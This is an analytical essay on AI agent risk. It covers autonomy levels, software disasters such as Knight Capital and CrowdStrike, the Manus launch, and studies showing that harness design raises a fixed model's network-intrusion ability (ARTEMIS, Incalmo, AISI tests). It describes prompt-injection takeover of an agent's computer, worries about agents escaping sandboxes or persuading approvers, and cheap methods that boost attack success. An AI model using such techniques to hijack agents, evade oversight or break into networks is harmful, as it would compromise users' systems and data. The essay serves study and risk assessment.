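The mail agent described earlier is a multi-step agent. Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks are "inherent" in the model and present at every level of autonomy. Others are "amplified", meaning that autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. Inaccuracy is both inherent and amplified. A model that gets facts wrong gives a bad answer at the lowest level, picks the wrong tool at a higher one, and in a multi-step agent builds further errors on the first. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to privacy, safety and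 security are amplified but not inherent. For example, an agent that can use a bank account to buy things can also empty the account.

Mitchell and colleagues' scheme therefore partly supports the inheritance view, since many of the weaknesses start in the model. But it also implies that the same model becomes more dangerous as a product maker moves it to higher levels of autonomy. The evidence is limited, because they sorted statements from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports and ran no experiments that held a model fixed while changing its autonomy.

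The levels also don't account for what an agent can access. A simple tool-calling program with a company's bank password can ruin the company, yet it ranks two levels below an agent that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer, which is at the highest of the five levels and can do little damage. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* similarly says that a mediocre model with wide permission to change records can be more dangerous than a better one with little access.

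People who favour full autonomy reply that humans make mistakes and act irrationally, and that machines could compensate for this. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can bring benefits in particular settings, but they see no clear benefit in removing human control altogether. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The example supports keeping a human check where a mistake would be irreversible. It is less relevant to a mail agent that archives newsletters, because after hundreds of them the user may be a worse judge of the next one than the model is.

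### Two large losses without modern AI

Ordinary software has already done serious damage because it had access and acted quickly. Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch for a different purpose, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

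On August 1, customers' orders switched on the old code, which could not detect when an order was complete. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending the trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old code there as well. Knight lost over $460 million and came to what the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) calls "the edge of bankruptcy".

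Several of the failures in the invented examples happened at Knight. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

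CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 also involved replication, because the company sent the same faulty file to many computers. Its Falcon security software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon files of new detection rules, which count as configuration data, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because the tests and the first live rules used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the last input, so the software never tried to read it. On July 19, a new rule required a specific value for that input. The program that checked rule files passed the file because it was written as if all 21 inputs would be available. Falcon then tried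 to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* quotes Microsoft's estimate that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that airlines stopped flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online. CrowdStrike began sending such files to a few machines first only after the outage.

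Knight's loss was severe for the firm, and other traders also got worse prices, but the loss was less than half of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage harmed many people and disrupted essential services. Its total cost would have reached $1 billion at an average of about $118 per device.

Both cases contradict the premise that serious harm requires competent planning, at least as a general rule about software. Knight's software did no planning, and the CrowdStrike rules that failed were separate from the machine learning in Falcon. Neither case shows how often an AI agent would fail in this way. A model usually takes seconds to produce each tool call, so an agent can't place 1,500 trades a second one by one, though it can write and start a program that does. CrowdStrike is the closer parallel, because a harness's instructions are also text that a product maker can change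 for every customer at once, and a bad change could go unnoticed until some customer's task depends on it.

### Would a careful model notice?

Defenders of the inheritance view can answer that most of these traps would catch only a careless model. A thoughtful human assistant would not email colleagues about a medical appointment, and would wonder why an invoice contained instructions. A reader commenting on the AI Snake Oil essay makes the related point that it is hard to call a model as smart as a person and also say it can't tell what people are using it for. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that models may be getting more careful.

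The strength of this reply depends on what the model can see and do. Dobbe, drawing on Leveson's work, lists four things a controller needs to keep a system safe: a goal that includes the safety limits, some understanding of the process it controls, a way to observe the state of that process, and a way to act on it. Better training can improve an AI model's goals and understanding, but the harness determines what the model can observe and do.

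The reply is most convincing where the warning signs are in the prompt. A careful model could ignore the line about bank details or ask the user about it. It could also leave the shared folders alone, keep the medical appointment out of the email, and change ten prices before changing 40,000. But it would have to do so every time, and Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. They add that a model may not recognise from an appointment's title that it is sensitive. Rules in the product can prevent such failures whichever model is inside. Doshi and colleagues tested this on a mathematical description of the calendar agent, not a working product, by having a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when there were no rules on where private data could go. It found none once the rules were added,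 and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

Like the agent with the mislabelled database, the payroll agent benefits from being careful only if the harness gives it a way to check. If its only command is "pay", the model can judge only by the folder's name.

The lost instruction is a harder problem still, because nothing shows the model that a sentence is missing. In harnesses where the model writes the shorter version itself, a better model may keep the right details. Otherwise, it could guard against forgotten instructions only by asking the bookkeeper before every payment, and a bookkeeper asked 400 times would soon click "yes" out of habit. A more cautious model can therefore make the approval problem worse. A very good model may have a similar effect, because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

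A model's carefulness does not prevent faults that bypass the model, such as OpenClaw's open gateway or a bad file like CrowdStrike's. If a product maker ships an update that turns off the approval step in 10,000 installations, the model in each one receives the same kind of prompt as before. It may issue a risky command as if the approval step were still in place, and the harness will run the command without asking the user.

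## The case that the harms are ordinary and containable

People who hold the third view accept that many of these failures will happen, and that agents will delete records, pay the wrong suppliers and send private details to the wrong people. But employees and ordinary programs make the same mistakes, and companies have long kept the damage small with backups, narrow permissions, insurance and the threat of lawsuits. On this view, agent products need the same precautions, and their makers should release them early enough to learn what goes wrong.

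### Manus and the case for shipping early

The launch of Manus in March 2025 set off an argument about early release. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup that had previously made a browser add-on called Monica. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) describes Manus as an agent that could screen job applicants, plan trips and analyse shares. Co-founder Yichao Ji called it "truly autonomous". A demonstration video spread quickly, and people competed for a limited number of invitations. Ji then confirmed that Manus ran on Claude and fine-tuned Qwen models.

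Early users disagreed about how good the agent was. One software developer, who had tried hundreds of AI tools, said he had seen nothing like it. Others found that it was slow, made factual mistakes, or crashed before finishing. A Duke University engineering professor called it "a half-finished product". Even Dean Ball, who preferred it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, saw it lose track of one task and enter an endless loop in another.

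Ball could find no published safety work on Manus, and the company had not said whether it had tested the agent against prompt injection. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he wrote that this was "probably a good thing" on balance. He argued that agents have real security problems, but people are unlikely to solve them by thinking alone, so someone has to deploy agents and see which weaknesses matter. He added that a startup had less to lose than OpenAI, whose mistakes could turn the public against AI as a whole. Even so, he would not give Manus his payment details.

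On the podcast ChinaTalk, Ball suggested that Manus was better than OpenAI's agent partly because it lacked guardrails. Another guest, the writer Rohit Krishnan, thought "safety" was the wrong word for products at this stage. He said they raised "engineering concerns" and concerns about misuse, and he wanted agents to work properly before anyone restrained them. He accepted that prompt injection was a new problem, but thought nobody would solve it without building agents.

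Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed. He described Manus as a slow, glitchy demonstration with no defences, which its makers had tuned to a few tasks that would impress influencers. He thought other companies had seen results this good or better and chosen to keep working. He also thought no sane person would use Manus for the tasks where it had an advantage. Ball had found that advantage in booking travel, which requires spending the user's money.

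Neither man would have trusted Manus with anything valuable. They disagreed about whether the public benefits when a company releases a product that a careful person would avoid. Ball's position is easier to accept for a small preview than for a product with many users and more access, because a few invited users can't lose much if they don't give the product their bank cards.

Ball expected people to forget Manus soon, but Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), and Manus announced its independence in August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2B Deal* (2026) reports that the separation required deleting some data going back to late December,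 and that Manus urged affected users to make backups. The threat to users' work came from a government order, and backups were the remedy, as they would be for any other software.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the launch of Manus, *Chinese Autonomous AI 'Manus' Sparks Future Risk Questions*, lists the product as a hazard, meaning that harm could plausibly follow, because nobody had reported actual harm. This is weak evidence that Manus was safe, because AI software produced the label from a few articles, mostly Turkish, that appeared within days of the launch. The OECD also warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

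### Finding a weakness and fixing it

A security flaw in Manus soon tested Ball's claim about learning from use. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over the computer Manus used for its work. According to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, he reported this on June 1, 2025, by emailing customer support, because he could find no other channel. The company replied, but when Rehberger published his findings, it was still unclear what the company would fix.

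Ball was right that examining a working product reveals weaknesses. But Rehberger found this one by deliberately attacking Manus, and the company could have paid someone to do that before the launch. It could also have published an address for security reports at almost no cost.

Manus was not unusual. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on similar flaws in agent products, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all had safety frameworks. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, notes that companies fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" had not done so within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave them. Willison thinks that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the products much less useful. If so, these companies knew about the flaws but had a commercial reason not to fix them.

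Liability and insurance could change that incentive by making someone pay for the harm. But Ball said on ChinaTalk that if Manus had caused a loss, an American court would have faced a user, several models and a Chinese company probably beyond its reach. He doubted that courts could sort this out case by case and preferred contracts that settle in advance who bears which loss. He also wondered whether AI companies might come to resemble insurers, which earn money by pricing risk. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, though, so if a dentist's agent leaks patients' records, the dentist's contract with the agent's maker may do nothing for the patients.

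### Controls that customers can apply

Customers can address some problems themselves without waiting for product makers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that people can supervise agents much as they supervise employees. He admits that one common method, having the agent ask permission before it runs a command, failed for him. He often didn't understand what Claude Code was trying to do, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

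Lee had more confidence in limiting access, because Claude Code could reach only the files in the folder where it was working. Other coding agents run each copy on a separate virtual computer. He points out that this kind of limit suits agents better than people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, but a company can start a new copy of an agent for each job and give it only the access it needs. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again.

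Finished work eventually has to leave the sandbox. Software companies already run automatic tests, have an experienced programmer review the work, record every change so that they can reverse it, and release it to perhaps 1% of users before everyone else. Lee thinks other important decisions follow a similar pattern, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone acts. This pattern works well for a factory blueprint but badly for a customer-service agent, because a company that reviews every reply before the agent sends it loses much of the benefit of having the agent.

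The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2024 that competition might force companies to cut back on checking. Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work faster with fewer reviews, but keep them because the harm from serious mistakes outweighs the time saved. He concedes that some organisations will supervise their agents badly. One of his readers objects instead that a capable enough AI could hack its way out of a sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans. This is a smaller worry for a fixed model than for a series of better ones. A product maker can test whether the model escapes from a particular sandbox, and no new model will make the result out of date, although a better harness might.

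### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument about context supports the second view, are also prominent defenders of the third, which they argue for in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A company can release an AI product to everyone overnight, but people and organisations take much longer to change how they work.

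They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. More complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

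If organisations are this cautious, an agent has to work reliably on small jobs before it gets large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible. The owner would shut it down long before anyone let a similar system run something important. They also think markets punish carelessness. Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records or habits than their rival Waymo, and both dropped out of the business. Social media companies did not face the same pressure, they say, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Markets could punish some agent failures but not others, since a firm will quickly notice a deleted database but may never learn which of its tools leaked a customer list.

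For the failures that remain, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends controls between approving every action and trusting the model completely, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit, narrow permissions, and actions that people can undo. For society, it recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

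Narayanan and Kapoor allow for an exception in their essay. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophic loss of data. They treat this as a reason to prevent such concentration, and they also warn that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them.

In 2026 they qualified their optimism further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that slow adoption doesn't restrain attackers, because a criminal doesn't need an organisation's approval to start using AI. They still prefer building resilience to restricting models, but find that governments have done too little to build it and that schools, hospitals and power grids are among the systems at real risk.

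### Adoption in 2026

Evidence from businesses mostly fits the prediction of slow adoption. Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform by December 2025, but investors had hoped for faster growth. Two months later, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's paid interface. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, while fields such as finance and customer service each accounted for only a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic concluded that people use agents in risky fields, "but not yet at scale".

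These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see whole tasks or tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. The sample also came from a single provider, which benefits if its customers seem careful.

The same research shows that people loosen their control as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which works only if the agent's mistakes unfold slowly enough to catch.

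The longest uninterrupted agent runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase stayed smooth when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, people's exposure to accidents can grow even if the models stay the same.

Individuals have moved faster than organisations. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (June 2026) reported that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and the sample included only people who had agreed to share their data. People who weren't software developers were the fastest-growing group of users. Since early 2026, ordinary people had also been letting agents manage their calendars and files.

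Regulators, lawyers and a purchasing department slow a hospital's adoption of agents. Someone who installs an agent at home has no such checks, nor does an employee who connects one to a work account without asking. Slow adoption therefore protects institutions better than it protects individuals, whose losses are usually smaller but who may all be using the same product. Reliability is also a concern. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

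### A million agents

An example with assumed figures illustrates when containment works. Suppose a product has a million agents in use, and each takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as changing a record or making a payment. One action in 10 million destroys something, at an average cost of $20,000. The agents would take 50 million actions a day and make five destructive errors, which would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

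Now suppose that the product maker sends out a faulty update, and that it causes the same $20,000 loss at many customers at once:

| Event | Destructive errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors over one year | 1,825 | $36.5 million |
| Faulty update that strikes 1% of agents | 10,000 | $200 million |
| Faulty update that strikes 5% of agents | 50,000 | $1 billion |

The separate errors are an ordinary business cost. They come to $36.50 per agent per year, and an insurer could cover them for that amount plus its expenses and profit. If the errors are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, their total annual cost is also easy to predict. It would stay within about 5% of $36.5 million in 19 years out of 20, and a day with 20 or more errors would occur about once in 8,000 years.

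The faulty update produces 50,000 errors in a day. An insurer that had collected only $36.50 per agent would need more than 27 years of premiums to pay the claims. The loss also reaches SB 53's $1 billion level, if it counts as a single incident. Even with a 3.65% chance of happening each year, such an event would add as much to the average annual loss as all the separate errors together.

Making errors rarer would not solve this problem, and a higher error rate would not by itself cause a catastrophe. If agents made a destructive error once in 100,000 actions, separate errors would cost $3.65 billion a year across 182,500 incidents. Insurance would then cost at least $3,650 per agent, and many customers would give up the product. The containment view relies on this market discipline, which works because losses arrive steadily and so show up in the price customers pay. A common-cause failure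 may not affect the price until it happens.

Backups reduce both kinds of loss. If customers can restore what they lost in 95% of cases, at a cost of $500 each, the average loss falls from $20,000 to $1,475. The separate errors then cost about $2.7 million a year, and the update that affects 5% of agents costs about $74 million. But this assumes that the agents can't also delete the backups and that 50,000 customers can get help at once. Backups also can't reverse a payment or recall a confidential email. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, the 50 million daily actions would include 400,000 irreversible ones.

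Narayanan and Kapoor's exception may therefore be too narrow. An agent could cause a billion-dollar loss without controlling almost every device. Losses of $20,000 each for 50,000 business customers would add up to $1 billion, as would losses of $200 each for 5 million home users.

Product makers can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few customers first, as Lee recommends. If a maker starts with 1% of its million agents and a fault affects 5% of those, the fault harms 500 customers and costs $10 million. This works only if the fault appears before the maker sends the update to everyone else. A fault that appears only when agents prepare month-end accounts could go unnoticed in a week-long trial, much as CrowdStrike's mismatch stayed harmless for months. Customers could also keep copies of the previous version, but hosted agents run on the maker's servers, and customers usually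 can't choose which version they get.

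## How much a better harness adds to a fixed model

Model providers test for dangerous abilities before they release a model, but they have to run each test in some harness, and a product maker may later build a better one. If better harnesses add a lot, a product can have dangerous abilities that the provider never measured, even with the same weights. The provider's results also describe the product if better harnesses add little, as expected under the inheritance view.

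### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a size on such gains. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, among them better prompts, tools and harnesses. Researchers had tried these on different tests, and ten extra points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain:

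compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the improved score without the improvement. If a model with a new tool does as well as a model without the tool that took five times as much compute to train, the tool's gain is 5.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). Its makers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times its compute, which shows only that the equivalent increase was more than 7-fold.

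Toolformer was fine-tuned, so it is not a fixed model, although the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the original compute. Other techniques in the review left the weights unchanged. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, and asking the model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many tests.

Davidson and colleagues had more trouble estimating the gain from agent harnesses. They estimated a gain above 10 for one harness on a set of programming problems, where it used about 80 times as much computation per answer. For two others they reported "not enough data". They ran no experiments of their own, so they needed published scores on the same test for a model with the improvement and a larger model without it. Researchers who try a harness on only one model don't produce both scores, and if that model is already the best available,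 no larger one exists to test.

A high gain on one test can also overstate how much a harness improves a model overall. More training usually helps with many kinds of task, but a tool or harness may help with only one, so a gain of 10 in programming doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with ten times the compute. Davidson and colleagues didn't establish how the gain changes as models grow, though they noticed that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

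They worried mainly about who could make such improvements. They estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could pay. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as training the model, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000, and a new prompt or harness needs no training.

### Experiments on breaking into networks

Later researchers measured the effect of a harness directly, by putting the same model into several harnesses. Some of this work concerns offensive security, where the ability is dangerous and success is easy to check. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. In penetration testing, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.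 Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and its seriousness. The team had built a harness called ARTEMIS for the purpose, and it also ran GPT-5 in two existing harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and a research harness called CyAgent:

| Harness around GPT-5 | Score | Professionals who scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

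The same model therefore ranked in the middle of the professionals or below all of them, depending on its harness. But the scores are based on few valid findings, about six for ARTEMIS with GPT-5 and four each for Codex and CyAgent, so a second run might have changed the order. Part of the difference was that ARTEMIS was built to keep working and used the full ten hours that counted, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours.

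Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of security puzzles that each involve a single computer. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and only keeps long, complicated work organised, which short puzzles don't require. A provider that tested GPT-5 only on such puzzles would have missed the difference between the two harnesses on the real network.

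In another ARTEMIS run, several models took turns supervising while Claude Sonnet 4 did most of the work. This run scored 95.2, higher than nine of the ten professionals, while Sonnet 4 in CyAgent had scored 23.6. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were thus about four points apart in CyAgent and 42 points apart in ARTEMIS. The comparison is loose because Sonnet 4 had help from other models in ARTEMIS, but it suggests that a good harness can widen the differences between models as well as raise their scores.

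Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 computers, and counted an attack as successful if the agent reached at least one important computer or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 networks with the best earlier harness, which used a prompt the team had written with an expert at a leading model provider. It succeeded in 37 with the team's own harness, Incalmo. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model use.

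In Incalmo, the model chooses what to attempt in general terms, and specialised components written by the researchers carry out the details. Much of the expertise is therefore in the harness, which contradicts the inheritance view's premise that a harness contains no intelligence. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded in most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness mattered more than the size of the model. But Caldera, an attack program with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks where the team ran it. Success required both a model that could plan and a harness that could carry out the plan.

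Incalmo's test networks contained only publicly known weaknesses. A harness that works well in one setting can also fail in another. When Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled early and found nothing, which they attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. A harness maker who knows roughly what the targets look like can build in the right procedures. The jump from 3 to 37 is therefore strong evidence that harnesses can unlock dangerous ability in a fixed model, but it does not show how large the gain would be on an unfamiliar network.

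Improvements can also be cheap and need no outside expertise. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download, on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high school students. The basic agent solved 58% on a single try. With less than $36 of computing, the team improved that rate by more than 40%, which would bring it above 81%. Of the five methods they tried, only further training on the model's own successes changed its weights. The most effective method was having the model revise its instructions after each failure.

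But this gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. The improved agent passed a puzzle if any of its attempts worked. That is fair when the target is a file on the attacker's own computer, but a company's login page might lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues distinguish these two situations and found the largest gains where an agent could start again without limit.

### Longer runs of the same model

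A product maker can also let an agent run for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect by varying the budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models on security tasks. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

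Extra tokens helped most on tasks where an agent could check its own work by running code or trying an attack. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

In earlier work with Irregular, a company that also tests models' security skills, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. A provider that stops its tests too early can therefore underestimate a model, and a customer willing to pay for longer runs may be the first to discover the extra capability. A provider can easily fix this by testing with a larger budget, but anticipating a harness like Incalmo is much harder.

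### The same model at 70% and 100%

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning test, show how much a harness can matter even for the strongest models. The agent plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the test, is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

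ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in an earlier comparison. The standard one works the same way for every provider's models, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

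| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The adapted harness cost less than the standard one at every setting, so higher spending doesn't explain its results. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. The standard harness made the model reconstruct things it had already worked out.

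The games are harmless, and OpenAI designed the features that the adapted harness uses, so it could easily have measured the higher score. The danger here is that a government tester or a customer who relies on a plain harness could conclude that a model is much weaker than it is in the provider's own products. This differs from the danger that a product maker will invent a harness that makes a model more capable than its provider knew.

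The gap between the best scores in the two harnesses fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best score in the adapted harness had already reached 99.9% and could hardly rise, so the smaller gap doesn't show that harnesses are becoming less important.

### When a more elaborate harness doesn't help

In other experiments, a more elaborate harness brought little or no gain. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared harnesses on machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds and trains models to compete with human entries in past competitions. Each comparison used the same model, hardware and 24-hour time limit. The paper's own simple harness, Malena, ran one long session in which the model could read and write files, run commands and use a few small tools. With every strong model tested, Malena matched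 or beat four elaborate open-source harnesses.

Adding features to Malena sometimes made it worse. In a test on 14 tasks, the simple version won a medal 55.7% of the time. Encouraging the model to delegate work to other agents lowered this to 45.2%, although that difference could be due to chance. With three agents working in parallel and messaging each other, the rate fell to 33.3%, and its margin of error no longer overlapped with the simple version's. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a study by Sghaier and others that tested 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses on a fixed model and found no statistically significant improvement.

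Yet the largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured also came from a change to the harness. They compared a model that could only send back a finished program with the same model working directly on the computer. Direct access greatly improved the strong models' results, and Gemma 4, a weaker model, also gained. Their results therefore support the view that access matters but count against elaborate control software. The most elaborate harness may still help weak models. With the small version of Gemma 4, one of the four rival harnesses had a higher average than Malena, though not by a clear margin.

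*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two versions of a Codex-based agent that differed in a single instruction. One version encouraged the agent to stop and report when it met difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without giving advice. This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and reasoning setting. On a set of command-line tasks, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

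The gains came with higher token use, and Rodionov couldn't tell how much was due to pausing and how much to the extra work. He also found that a fixed rule could improve on the agent's own judgement. The agent already had instructions for restarting a lost game, but having the harness restart it instead closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3. The model had the relevant information in both cases but used it less reliably than the program did.

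The gains are much smaller than Incalmo's, partly because the changes to the harness are smaller. One sentence of instructions is unlikely to add as much as a collection of expert-written components. The tasks also differ. Machine-learning engineering is close to what providers train their models to do, and Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that such training now replaces much of what harnesses used to supply. Providers have less reason to train a model to attack company networks, so a harness may add more on that task.

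### What a newer model can add

Some of the largest recent gains came from new models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

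| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models broke in without human help. They formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. A person writing a harness for a weaker model would have had to supply some of that. Similarly, when ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model wrote its own programs to find routes and predict how guards would move.

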